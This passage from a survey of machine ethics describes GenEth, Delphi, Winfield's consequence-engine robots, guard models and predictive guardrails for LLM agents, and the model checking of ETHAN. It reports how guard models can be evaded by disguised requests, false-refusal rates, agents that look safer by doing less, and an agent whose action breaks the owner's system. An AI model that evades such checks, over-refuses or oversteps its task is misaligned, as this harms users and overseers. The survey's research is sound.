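After six driving cases, GenEth had a principle with five alternative conditions. One makes an action preferable if it is better at keeping the car in its lane, regardless of its other effects. Another makes an action preferable if it is better at preventing imminent harm. These conditions conflict when a driver has swerved across the line to avoid a pedestrian and the automated system would steer back. Taking control is better for staying in lane, but leaving the driver alone is better for the pedestrian, so the principle ranks each action above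 the other. This fault can be found by reading the printed rule, without testing it in a car. Anderson and Anderson expected further cases to refine the principle, and a verdict on this one would force GenEth to tighten the lane condition.

To evaluate GenEth, Anderson and Anderson put 28 questions to five ethicists and compared their answers with the program's. The questions covered medication reminders, refusals of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with GenEth in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on each question. However, one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers, about 85%.

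About 60% of the questions were also training cases. For those, the comparison mainly measured whether outside ethicists agreed with the verdicts GenEth had been given, rather than whether GenEth could extend them to new situations. Refusals of treatment caused the most disagreement, although the MedEthEx team had chosen medical ethics partly because its experts agree more than those in most other fields.

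Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, extended the approach from giving advice to choosing actions, both in simulation and on a real Nao, a small humanoid robot. The robot chose among six actions: charging its battery, reminding a patient to take medication, looking for tasks, engaging with the patient, warning a patient who had not complied, and notifying an overseer. Sensor readings and information from the overseer determined how far each action would satisfy seven duties, such as keeping commitments, staying ready and minimising harm. The robot then used the learned principle to rank the actions by comparing them in pairs, and carried out the top one. It could repeat the decision about ten times a second.

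Here the principle determined everything the robot did during the day, including when it recharged, whereas a governor only blocks actions that another component proposes. That makes contradictions in the principle more serious. A principle like the one for driving could rank each of two actions above the other, and the sorted order might then depend on which action came first in the list.

### Precedents without a verdict

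Bruce McLaren also worked from judged cases but did not try to derive a principle from them. His program *SIROCCO* deals with professional engineering ethics, where the written principles are abstract and hard to define precisely enough to deduce an answer from the facts. McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, observed that experts nevertheless link principles to particular facts when they explain their decisions. Those links define a principle through examples, much as a court's past decisions show what counts as "reasonable care".

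SIROCCO used the links to predict which principles and past cases would be relevant to a new problem, leaving the verdict to people. It made these predictions better than both a program that searched the full text of the cases and a version of SIROCCO without the links.

That restraint limits the damage from a mistake. If SIROCCO retrieves an irrelevant case about a bridge inspection, an engineer can recognise the error and ignore the case, whereas a wrong verdict from the Nao's principle directly affects the robot's behaviour. Because someone has to read the precedents, the method would be useless for a robot making ten decisions a second, though it suits an ethics committee that meets once a month.

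### From four cases to 1.7 million

All of these systems needed a person to describe each case in a special notation. Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021, accepts ordinary English. Its developers trained a language model on about 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations by paid online workers. Delphi rates helping a friend as good, but helping a friend spread fake news as bad.

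*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reported that Delphi matched the crowd's judgement on 92.8% of examples it had not seen, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, then the best-known language model. The public sent Delphi more than four million queries.

Part of that gap arose because the test examples, though new to Delphi, came from the same collection as its training data. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-3 reached 82.8% when its instructions included some worked examples, while the later GPT-4 scored 79.5% without any. Delphi reached 86.9% with only 0.1% of its training examples, so most of the 1.7 million judgements added only the last few percentage points.

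The developers also wrote 259 situations with added context to test whether Delphi could adjust its judgments. It handled many of these changes well. For example, it judged that killing a bear is wrong, killing it to save a child is okay, and killing it to please a child is wrong. No rule-writer would have listed all three cases, and this flexibility was Delphi's main advance over the earlier systems.

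Other changes in wording showed how shallow Delphi's judgements could be. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children as reasonable, $15,000 or $15 million as okay, and $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors to the website soon elicited racist, sexist and pro-genocide answers, and a disclaimer was added within days.

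Delphi's developers later tested it on 38 statements of human rights combined with 213 social groups, counting every disagreement as an error. Delphi failed on 1.3% of statements worded like "poor people have the right to own property", but on only 0.2% when the developers changed "have" to "should have". The original wording can be read as a description of the world, where poor people often lack such rights in practice, and Delphi had no way to get clarification from the user. Delphi also made cultural errors, such as labeling it normal to eat with the left hand in India, where many people consider it unclean.

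### Can a crowd be wrong about ethics?

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argued that models such as Delphi are "unsafe at any accuracy". They objected first to the description of Delphi as a model of what people think. Delphi labels an act wrong instead of reporting, as a survey can, that most respondents disapprove of it, and that label is a moral instruction whatever Delphi's developers intended.

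They also objected to averaging people's moral judgments. A crowd's average guess of an ox's weight is often close, and a scale can confirm it. Moral judgments can't be checked this way, and majorities have supported slavery and the persecution of gay people. Discrimination against Roma is still common in much of Europe, so a model trained on European opinion might reproduce it and count as accurate. Finally, people change such views by arguing about them, but a model that gives a verdict without reasons offers no argument to dispute and leaves nobody to hold responsible.

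The force of the averaging objection depends partly on how Delphi is used. A historian could use it to learn what American crowdworkers thought in 2020 without treating its answers as instructions, and Jiang and colleagues now describe it as a system that predicts the judgements of US participants, who were mostly educated and white. But when such a model decides what an agent may do, its predictions work as rules. The objection then has force because it separates agreement with the crowd from correctness, which Delphi's score combines.

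The 2025 account accepts that judgements from the crowd need correction from above. One remedy was extra training data on questions of social justice, which reduced the failures on the human-rights statements from 1.3% to 0.7%. The other, Delphi-Hybrid, adds symbolic reasoning:

1. The system rewrites the situation in several ways and splits it into parts. "Mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good" yields "mass genocide" and "achieve a greater good", among others.
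2. Delphi judges each version and each part, while ten written principles, such as not killing, supply further judgements.
3. The system links these judgements in a graph that records which of them contradict each other.
4. A solver finds the overall answer that violates the fewest or least important constraints, and rejects the judgements that do not fit.

A reader can see from the graph, for instance, that the rule against killing overrode the appeal to a greater good. This restores some of the transparency that MedEthEx had offered. But most of the individual judgements still come from Delphi, and the graph does not explain why Delphi made them.

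### Learning reasons from corrections

Another way to keep the principle readable is to learn reasons one at a time. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built an agent that delivers a package across a narrow bridge in a simulated world. People on the bridge may fall into the water, or the agent may accidentally knock them in, and they drown unless the agent rescues them.

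At first the agent may have no reason to rescue a drowning person, so it continues its delivery. A "moral judge" then tells it that it had a reason to attempt a rescue. The agent adds a defeasible rule, $D \to \varphi_R$, where $D$ means that someone is in the water and $\varphi_R$ is the duty to rescue. Feedback can likewise teach it $B \to \varphi_C$, where $B$ means that someone is on the bridge and $\varphi_C$ is the duty not to push anyone off. If the agent cannot fulfil both duties, further feedback establishes which has priority. Separate components carry out the duties. One prevents forbidden moves, and another has learned how to perform a rescue.

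Corrections to GRACE's therapy assistant work in much the same way and have the same drawback, because they come only after someone has been harmed or nearly harmed. A simulator is a good place for the first accidents because no one gets hurt there.

In initial tests, the agent learned to reason from the feedback and to act on its conclusions. But the moral judge was a program following rules, so the agent was recovering reasons a person had already written down. Human judges would sometimes disagree or change their minds.

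The purpose of having a learned ranking is that people can easily dispute it. Dargasz suggests that an agent that ranks rescuing people above not pushing them could justifiably push one person off the bridge to save another from drowning. Many people would be appalled, but they could object to that specific priority and have it reversed without retraining the part of the agent that controls how it crosses a bridge.

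### Guard models

Most of today's systems that learn from judged cases are guard models, and their training is closer to Delphi's than to GenEth's. Other researchers soon used Delphi in this role, to steer agents in text-based games away from harmful actions and to make chat systems safer.

Developers start with a collection of texts, which may be users' requests, a model's answers or an agent's proposed tool calls. People, or another language model, label each one as allowed or not under some policy, often with a category such as fraud or self-harm. If $s_n$ is a text and $j_n$ its label, training adjusts the model to minimise

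$$-\sum_{n} \log p(j_n \mid s_n)$$

which penalises it for giving a low probability to the label that people chose. In use, the guard model returns a label or a probability, and a threshold turns the probability into a decision.

This formula handles disagreement differently from GenEth. If seven of ten labelers allow a message, the penalty is smallest when the model gives "allowed" a probability of 0.7, so the message passes at a threshold of 0.5. The three who objected may have noticed something important, but the model receives only their votes. GenEth would have stopped and required an ethicist to explain what the two groups saw differently.

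Changing a policy is also harder. Suppose the online shop trains a guard model on past refund requests, labelled under its thirty-day limit, and then extends the limit to sixty days. A programmer could change a hand-written rule in seconds, but the guard model has no line containing the number 30. The shop has to relabel the requests made between days 31 and 60 and retrain the model. Some guard models avoid this by reading the policy along with each request, so the shop only has to edit a sentence. Even then, a model trained on thousands of refusals of day 45 requests may keep refusing them. The shop can check for this by testing the model on requests that the old and new policies treat differently.

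### Missed harms and false refusals

Recent error rates vary widely by task. The 2026 governor for robot arms uses a small language model that learned from labelled descriptions of actions. It missed 33% of the unacceptable actions and flagged 22% of the acceptable ones. In the 2025 comparison of checkers for web agents, false-alarm rates ranged from 4.8% for ShieldAgent, which also uses explicit rules, to 16.6% for GPT-4o checking one rule at a time.

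Even the lower figure can mean a lot of false refusals, because most requests are harmless. Let $q$ be the share of requests that are unacceptable, $h$ the share of those that the checker catches, and $f$ the share of acceptable requests that it blocks. The proportion of its blocks that are mistakes is

$$\frac{(1-q)f}{(1-q)f + qh}$$

The 2026 governor for robot arms flagged 21.6% of the acceptable descriptions in its test and caught about two thirds of the unacceptable ones, which made up nearly half of the total. If only one request in a hundred were unacceptable in ordinary use and the error rates stayed the same, the governor would block about 2,140 of the 9,900 acceptable requests in every 10,000 and catch 67 of the 100 unacceptable ones, so 97% of its blocks would be mistakes. A checker with ShieldAgent's false-alarm rate of 4.8% and perfect detection would still block about 475 acceptable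 requests to stop 100 unacceptable ones. An owner who sees four or five false refusals for every correct one may well turn the checker off.

These rates are less dependable on unfamiliar material. Jiang and colleagues gave Delphi 100 examples from one of two hate-speech collections and tested it on the other. It beat the best rival by 8.5% in one direction and only 1.3% in the other. They also gave it 100 examples for each of several moral frameworks, such as utilitarianism and virtue ethics, and its relative improvement over other models ranged from 2.5% to 100.9%. Early training on moral judgements apparently helps with new tasks, but how much it helps is hard to predict. A developer who moves a guard model from a shop to a clinic cannot assume that its old score still holds. People can also evade guard models by disguising what they want, so accuracy on ordinary requests overstates the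 protection against a determined user.

### Coverage or a principle

MedEthEx could judge only 18 cases, whereas Delphi could respond to anything a visitor typed. Guard models also return an answer for every request, including those their developers never imagined. This coverage is probably essential for an agent that reads strangers' emails all day, because no ethicist could score each email on three duties before the agent replied.

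A patient who disagrees with MedEthEx can point to the condition $\Delta_a \geq 3$ and argue that autonomy should not always take priority when a life is at stake, whereas a customer whose request a guard model refuses can only say that the answer is wrong. Even if the model produces an explanation, it may not describe what determined the label, so refuting it may not change the next decision.

The ox example suggests that learned judgement is safest on questions of fact. Whether a message threatens self-harm, or whether a photograph shows a broken kettle, is largely a question of this kind, and further evidence can often settle it. A guard model that answers such questions reasons from evidence, and more labelled examples should make it better. Whether a patient's privacy should give way to the threat of self-harm is a different kind of question. With more labels, the model would learn more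 precisely what the labellers prefer, but the patient would still have no principle to challenge.

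## Predicting consequences before acting

A machine can predict what a proposed action would do and judge the result, rather than compare the action with thousands of earlier examples as a guard model does. Alan Winfield's group in Bristol built the best-known robots that use prediction in this way. They are built around a consequence engine, an internal simulator that predicts how each possible action would affect the robot and others.

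### Four actions and a hole

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) explains the engine using a robot and a person who are both heading for a hole in the ground. The engine simulates each of the robot's four possible actions from the current positions, and a separate part scores the danger to the robot and to the person from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). A low-speed collision scores 4.

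| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |

The robot then chooses by a short rule. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, it picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it picks the action least dangerous for the person. Here the person's scores differ, and the lowest is 4, so the robot goes right and bumps into her before she reaches the hole. If she had been well away from the hole, all her scores would have been 0, and the robot would have gone left or stood still.

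Arkin's governor treats inaction as safe, but this engine scores standing still like any other action, and here standing still gets a score of 10 for the person. The robot can therefore intervene as well as hold back. Winfield and colleagues point out the resemblance to Asimov's first law, which forbids a robot to injure a human or to let one come to harm through inaction.

The rule doesn't weigh the person's score against the robot's, so any difference in the person's score overrides the robot's. Suppose one action scores 1 for the person and 0 for the robot, while another scores 0 for the person and 10 for the robot. The robot would choose the first, wrecking itself to spare her a slight bump. That may be right for a cheap robot, but a robot that other patients depend on would make the same choice.

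### Thirty futures every half second

The experiments used small wheeled robots called e-pucks in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. The hole was a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. Robot A had the consequence engine. Robot H, which stood in for the person, drove straight ahead and avoided obstacles but could not detect the hole.

Robot A ran its engine every half second. The simulator was about 600 times faster than real time, so it could simulate 0.5 × 600 = 300 seconds of movement in each cycle. Winfield and colleagues simulated each action for 10 seconds, in which A could travel at most a metre, so A could test about 30 actions per cycle. Each action was a move to one point on a grid around the hole and A's goal. A formula replaced the hand-written scores in the table. It favoured points close to A's goal, and when H was in danger, a stronger term favoured points close to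 H.

In the first trial, A was alone and avoided the hole every time. In the second, H headed for the hole. A left its route and got in H's way, which triggered H's obstacle avoidance and turned H aside. A then continued to its goal. A saved H in every run.

A relied on an external tracking system for the robots' positions and used its own sensors only to avoid nearby obstacles. The simulator and the engine ran on a laptop connected by wifi. The researchers had also programmed the map in advance, so A could not have responded to a change in the arena. The trials tested whether A chose well when it had nearly perfect information, much as other systems had when users typed in the facts.

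### Two people in danger

The third trial added another stand-in, H2, at the same distance from the hole as H. Winfield (2014), in a blog post also called *Towards an Ethical Robot*, explains that the group gave A no rule for choosing between them, partly because they thought ethicists should write such a rule and partly because they wanted a balanced dilemma. In 33 runs, A saved one robot 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times, so it saved at least one in about 58% of runs.

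A had enough time to save one robot in the runs where it saved neither. In the videos, it started towards one robot, turned towards the other and reached neither in time. Its controller kept no record of what it had been doing. Every half second, the engine scored all the actions again from the current positions, and when two rescues scored nearly the same, a small movement could reverse their order. The successes depended partly on luck. The robots never started at exactly the same place and moment, so A sometimes detected one danger before the other and got far enough to complete the rescue.

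A reader of the blog pointed out that Asimov had already dealt with this problem in fiction. In *The Robots of Dawn*, a robot facing two equal harms picks one action at random and sticks to it. Sticking to it matters because a robot that chose again at random every half second would dither too.

### Orders, danger and a humanoid robot

In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) rebuilt the engine for the Nao humanoid robot and added obedience. A second Nao played the human. The researchers designated one of the arena's two tables as dangerous. About once a second, the robot considered up to five places to walk to: the two tables and three points on the human's expected path. It inferred the human's destination from the direction of the human's gaze and assumed a straight path there.

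If the simulation left someone $d$ metres from the dangerous table, their safety was

$$I = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(d - 0.25)}}$$

The robot counted an action as safe for the human if it left the human with a score above 0.75, which meant more than about 36 centimetres from the danger. It ranked these actions by the robot's own safety and by whether they followed any order. It ranked all other actions by the human's safety alone.

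Four experiments tested these priorities using the same code:

| Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| Its goal was the dangerous table, and the human stood still and gave no order | Went to the safe table |
| The human ordered it to the dangerous table | Obeyed |
| The human walked towards the dangerous table | Blocked the way, ending up closer to the danger than the human |
| The human did the same after ordering the robot to the other table | Blocked the way first, then obeyed |

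The robot again relied on external tracking, and it could walk at 8 centimetres a second while the human managed only 3.

To prevent needless switching, the robot changed course only if the best action scored at least 0.2 higher than the next best. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, reports that when the robot had two people to save, it still set off towards one and then turned to the other in three of five trials, and calls it "pathologically indecisive". The safety score may change too sharply with distance for the margin to help much. At distances around 25 centimetres, moving someone's predicted position by 8 centimetres changes the score by about 0.2.

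### What a physics simulator leaves out

A physics simulator predicts positions and speeds, which largely determine the harm from a collision but not whether a robot violates someone's privacy. A simulator could predict that a care robot will enter a bedroom with its camera facing the bed, but whether this is an intrusion depends on whether the patient has agreed to it, and the robot's path would be the same either way.

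In *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016), an earlier version of the Nao study, Vanderelst and Winfield say their design can be used only if an action's outcome can be predicted well enough and the action's desirability can be calculated from that outcome. They argue that a patient's refusal of medicine meets both conditions. The robot should keep reminding the patient as long as the harm from missing the dose, or the benefit of taking it, is above a threshold. But a health worker or a database would supply the figures for harm and benefit, so the simulator would contribute little. The patient's autonomy would be represented only by the height of the threshold.

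Rescuing people can conflict with their autonomy. If the person walking towards the hole were an engineer who had come to inspect it, the scores in the table would be the same, and the robot would still bump into her. In some later experiments, Winfield's group tried a partial remedy, which was to get the missing fact by asking, as with the payroll file. The robot called out "danger!", and if the human stand-in replied "ok, understood", the robot reclassified the stand-in from irresponsible to responsible and did not intervene.

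### Forecasting what a tool call will do

A language-model agent works with files, web pages and databases, which a physics simulator does not cover, so researchers often use another language model instead. ToolEmu, a 2023 system for testing agents before they are used, had a language model imitate an agent's tools. Researchers could then see what the agent would do with a bank account, for example, without connecting it to a real one. Several guardrails from 2025 and 2026 make forecasts while the agent is working and use them to stop or change its actions.

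*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why predicting consequences might help. To get a project running, an agent changes the computer's main version of the Python programming language. The project works, but other programs that relied on the old version break, and the owner may have to reinstall the whole system. A checker that considered only the current step would probably allow the change.

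SafePred prompts a general-purpose language model to predict how an agent's proposed action will change the screen and affect the task in the long run. The model does not simulate the steps in between. The same model lists any policies the outcome would violate, and these violations determine a risk score. If the score is too high, the agent receives an explanation and must revise its action and plan.

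Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *ProbGuard*, which they first released as Pro2Guard, use a much simpler predictor. People reduce each situation to a few yes-or-no facts. For a kitchen robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state, and the program counts how often one state follows another in recorded runs. If state $i$ occurred $n_i$ times, state $j$ followed it $n_{ij}$ times, and $k_i$ different states could have followed it, the estimated probability of moving from $i$ to $j$ is

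$$P(j \mid i) = \frac{n_{ij} + 1}{n_i + k_i}$$

Because of the added 1, a move that is possible but absent from the records still gets a probability above zero. The driving tests used the plain frequencies instead. ProbGuard uses these probabilities to calculate the chance that the run will stay safe to the end. If that chance falls below a threshold $\theta$, ProbGuard stops the agent or adds a warning to the agent's instructions.

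In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network that compresses an agent's history into a fixed-size summary and predicts the next summary. From this it estimates both the immediate danger and the risk that has built up over the run. *SeerGuard* (2026) applies consequence prediction to agents that operate mobile phones.

The three systems faced different tests, so their results are not directly comparable:

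| | SafePred | ProbGuard, driving tests | DreamGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Language model | Table of transition probabilities | Small neural network |
| Horizon | Next screen and long-term effect on the task | Rest of the run | Next state, with training on risks several steps away |
| Accuracy | Labelled 90.6% of steps correctly | Warned before the violation in all seven scenarios | Intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of long unsafe runs |
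| False alarms | 4.5% of safe steps | None at $\theta = 0.3$, 75% of safe scenarios at 0.5, all of them at 0.7 | Live test reports 90.4% task utility instead |
| Cost | Nearly twice the text to process and three times the delay | About 0.1 seconds per check | 0.025 seconds per check |

SafePred was only slightly more accurate than the best checkers that made no forecasts. One of these labelled 89.4% of steps correctly and raised false alarms on only 2.5% of the safe ones. SafePred should have had its biggest advantage on tasks with long-term risks. With SafePred as its guardrail, the agent complied with policy on all 44 of these tasks, but that was only three more than it managed without a guardrail.

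ProbGuard's longest warning came 38.66 seconds before a collision, but at the threshold that produced it, ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At the threshold with no false alarms, its average warning ranged from 15.84 seconds in one scenario to a hundredth of a second in another, too short to be useful. The software driving the car in these tests was not a language model.

ProbGuard's household tests used a language model, and the results depended heavily on how the system responded to a forecast. Without ProbGuard, the agent behaved unsafely in 40.6% of cases and completed 59.4% of its tasks. Stopping the agent whenever its predicted chance of staying safe fell below 90% cut unsafe behaviour to 2.6% of cases, but also cut completed tasks to 10.4%. Warning it at the same threshold reduced unsafe behaviour to 14.1% of cases, and it still completed 47.7% of its tasks.

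### Do the forecasts make agents safer?

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, ran four models as agents, first without a predictor and then with a gate based on SafePred's design. The gate checked proposed actions and sent any it blocked back to the agent for revision.

| Agent's model | Safety score in digital work, without and with the gate | Household tasks completed safely, without and with the gate |
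|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8, 85.1 | 23.0%, 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5, 72.2 | 20.4%, 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4, 74.5 | 28.3%, 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5, 78.3 | 27.5%, 26.0% |

The gate raised every model's safety score in digital work, but only Gemini did better with it in the household tasks. It also made the models process about six times as much text in digital work and three times as much in the household tasks.

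Even the improvements in digital work do not prove that the forecasts were good, because an agent can also break fewer rules by doing less. Zhao and colleagues reversed the forecasts, so that the gate tended to block actions predicted to be safe. The Qwen agent's safety score then rose to 90.1, while its task-completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7.

### World models, scores and fresh decisions

A predictive layer can fail because its world model, the part that predicts what will happen, is wrong. Winfield's robots assumed that others would keep going straight unless something got in their way. This worked in a corridor test, where a robot with a predictive layer kept a safe distance from five others that made no predictions. In another test, two robots with predictive layers approached each other. In one of five runs, each turned into the other's path, as pedestrians sometimes do, because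 it had predicted that the other would go straight.

Language-model predictors have trouble looking far ahead. Zhao and colleagues found that several missed many more risks after the first action, although their overall accuracy stayed fairly high because most steps were harmless. They also tried running each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment, which gives about the best possible forecast of one step. Gemini's safety score in digital work rose from 72.2 with ordinary forecasts to 82.4, so poor prediction had probably been lowering its score. Qwen and GLM did not improve, which suggests that most of their remaining violations had other causes or developed over several steps.

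ProbGuard's world model can also fail when people leave out relevant facts. If it doesn't include what is in the pan, it can't distinguish boiling water from hot oil. The model learned from only 30 runs per task or driving scenario. According to its developers' analysis, it would need at least 185 to guarantee with 95% confidence that its estimated probabilities were within 0.1 of the true ones.

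A system can predict an outcome correctly and still score it badly. Winfield mentions that the Nao would favour the slower of two people in danger, an unintended side effect of how it selected actions. He also notes how easily the same design can produce a deceptive or aggressive robot. Chen and colleagues found a similar weakness in SafePred, which can misjudge a correctly predicted outcome when its policies are vague. Someone has to fix these errors by writing better rules, since more simulation would not correct them.

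One of Zhao and colleagues' household cases combines both kinds of error with a third, making each decision afresh, which also made Winfield's robots dither. An agent has to pour water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The gate blocks the action and advises switching off the strip, but the strip cannot be switched off in this environment, so the advice rests on a mistaken world model. The agent tries, fails and proposes pouring again. This time the predictor mentions the live strip but rates the risk at only 0.45, below the limit of 0.7, partly because pouring is the point of the task. The gate lets the agent pour, and the agent fails the safety check. The hazard was the same both times, but the first refusal did not affect the second decision.

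The gate's failure, of which there is a single recorded case, only partly resembles that of Winfield's robots. Robot A lost time switching between two good actions, whereas the gate eventually allowed a bad one. DreamGuard averages its estimates of accumulated risk over recent steps, so one low estimate does not cancel the earlier ones. A similar average might have kept the gate closed, but it would not have helped robot A, which had rated both dangers correctly and needed a record of which rescue it had started.

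## Proving that an agent follows its rules

Winfield's robot saved the person in every trial with one person in danger, but those trials covered only a few of the ways someone can walk towards a hole. Engineers who need to know what a program does in every case use formal verification, which replaces trials with mathematical proof. The usual method for ethics layers has been model checking.

### A refund agent with six states

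Suppose the online shop's agent must get a member of staff to approve a refund before paying it. To keep the model small, the customer can ask for either £150 or £500, and can switch between them until the agent pays. The agent must never pay an amount that staff have not approved:

$$\Box(\text{paid}(x) \to \text{approved}(x))$$

The box means "always", so the formula has to hold at every moment of every run.

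A model checker starts from the customer's first request and follows every possible next step by the customer, the staff and the agent. If the first version of the program records that staff have approved the request but not the amount, the checker will report a counterexample in which the customer asks for £150, a member of staff approves it, the customer changes the request to £500, and the agent pays £500. A tester could easily miss this sequence, because few customers change a request just before payment.

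The programmer then changes the program so that editing the request cancels the approval. The corrected model has only six states, since the request is for one of two amounts and is waiting, approved or paid. A customer could switch between the amounts forever, so there are infinitely many possible runs. But the checker can stop following a run once it returns to a state it has already examined, so examining the six states is enough to prove the rule for every run of the model.

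The result is reliable only if the model is accurate. If the programmer had left out the customer's ability to change the request, the checker would have passed the faulty program. Models also grow quickly as customers are added, a problem known as state-space explosion. Two independent customers give 36 combinations of states, and ten give about 60 million.

### ETHAN's emergency plans

Louise Dennis and her colleagues designed ETHAN, the program that ranks emergency plans for unmanned aircraft, with model checking in mind. ETHAN is a BDI agent, a program that chooses plans by reasoning over explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues described a prototype in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013).

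In normal flight, ETHAN uses plans from its programmers, which Dennis and colleagues assumed to be ethical. If none of these applies or works, it asks a planner for new ones. The planner labels each new plan with the principles it might violate, and each principle has a rank, with higher numbers for more serious violations. ETHAN compares the plans' most serious violations first and moves down a rank only when they tie. In one scenario, the aircraft is low on fuel and has three places to land:

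| Landing site | Principles at risk, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Field with power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

ETHAN rejects the field with people because of the violation at rank 5. The road and the power lines tie at rank 4, but the power lines also involve a violation at rank 3, so ETHAN lands on the road. In a second scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail on a runway, and it turns into the runway lights to avoid a staff member and a manned aircraft. In a third, another aircraft approaches head-on. ETHAN turns right, as the Rules of the Air require, but the other aircraft keeps coming. ETHAN then turns left, and when that also fails, it returns to base.

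Dennis and colleagues verified the third scenario, allowing the other aircraft to appear or disappear at any point. Let $\varphi_3$ be the risk of hitting something on the ground and $\varphi_4$ the risk of hitting another aircraft, which ranks higher. One of the properties they proved was

$$\Box\big(B\,\text{concern}(\varphi_3) \to B\,\text{others violate}([\varphi_3, \varphi_4])\big)$$

where $B$ means "the agent believes". In words, whenever the chosen plan risks hitting something on the ground, every other untried plan risks either that or hitting another aircraft. Three more properties of the same form covered the other principles. Each check took between 21 and 25 seconds and explored 54 states.

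Together, the four properties mean that ETHAN violates a principle only when every alternative violates something at least as serious, but they do not guarantee the best choice. After the left turn fails, ETHAN can either return to base, which risks hitting an aircraft, or make an emergency landing, which carries the same risk and risks two further violations. An agent that chose the landing would still satisfy all four properties. Dennis and colleagues say that similar properties could establish that the agent always picks the most ethical option. In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) report proving that the agent does so "to the best of its beliefs".

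An apparent misprint in the 2013 paper shows that such a proof can succeed even when the ranking isn't sensible. For the brake failure, the text ranks hitting a manned aircraft as most serious, but the printed program numbers the principles in the opposite order. With those numbers, ETHAN would continue straight into the manned aircraft. If someone had also written the property from the printed numbers, the check would have passed, because the agent would have been following its ranking.

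### The consequence engine on a grid

Winfield's consequence engine was harder to verify because it was not written for a model checker. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) used AJPF, a model checker for agent programs that run in Java. The original engine was in Python, and its robots moved through continuous space, which has infinitely many positions. The researchers therefore wrote a new engine in Java and replaced the arena with a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. The robot could move to any square in one step, and each of two people had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step. The new engine also used strict priorities instead of the original's weighted scores. The proofs apply only to the new engine on this grid, so they do not cover the robots in Bristol.

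AJPF proved that a person never fell into the hole if the robot believed both that they were in danger and that it had a safe path to them. It could not prove that nobody ever fell in, because in this model somebody sometimes did. A second checker, which calculates probabilities, found that the first person never fell in and the second fell in about 72% of the time. The robot always began by moving to the far corner, the closest it could safely get to its goal, which put the hole between it and the second person. The engine evaluated one action at a time, so it did not account for the possibility that a safe first move would leave the robot unable to help.

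Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine without the grid. It had to choose among four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four bad outcomes: the person in the hole, the robot in the hole, the person in a collision or the robot in a collision. That gives 16 possible predictions for each action and 65,536 for all four. With $\text{hole}(a)$ meaning that the engine predicts action $a$ will leave a person in the hole, they proved

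$$\Box\big(\text{selected}(a_1) \land \text{hole}(a_1) \to \text{hole}(a_2) \land \text{hole}(a_3) \land \text{hole}(a_4)\big)$$

The engine therefore selects an action that puts someone in the hole only if every other action would too. This result is more general than the one for the grid because it holds for any set of predictions, including wrong ones.

### From two options to three

When people rewrite a program by hand for a checker, the two versions may differ. To reduce this risk, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues wrote a library for programming BDI agents in Python and a translator that automatically converts an agent's rules for the checker AJPF (*On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, 2019). The rules they verified also controlled a real Nao robot, but the proof did not cover the calculations behind the rules, such as those of distance.

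The researchers used Asimov's laws as a test code, while acknowledging the laws' obvious shortcomings. They demonstrated five situations once each. The robot avoided danger, walked towards it when ordered, and postponed its own task or an order so that it could block another robot, which stood in for a person in danger. The proofs covered the choice between tasks. For example, if the chosen task put the robot in more danger than another task would have, then the other task must have left the robot further from where a person had ordered it to go, or left the person in more danger.

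With two tasks to choose from, each check took less than a minute and explored 1,192 states. With three, the researchers stopped the checker after a week. One difficulty was that the checker also covered impossible situations, in which the first task was better than the second, the second better than the third, and the third better than the first. The program then chose nothing because no task was best. The researchers added the assumption that such circles never occur, and argued informally that real-world distances don't form them. The checks then took between 64 and 76 hours each and explored 1,708,076 states, over 1,400 times as many as with two tasks.

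Bremner and colleagues considered it enough to check the rules with three tasks because the robot's planner adds three when a person is in danger. But the robot also kept its two original options, so it compared five tasks in the rescue demonstrations. The rules treat every pair of tasks the same way, so a failure with five is unlikely, but the check did not rule it out.

Despite these limits, the verification guide *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) recommends, in its first "recipe", leaving an autonomous system's high-level decisions to symbolic programs that engineers can check, such as BDI agents. Rafael Cardoso and colleagues took this approach in 2021 when they built ethical governors in BDI agents.

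### The house that would not evacuate

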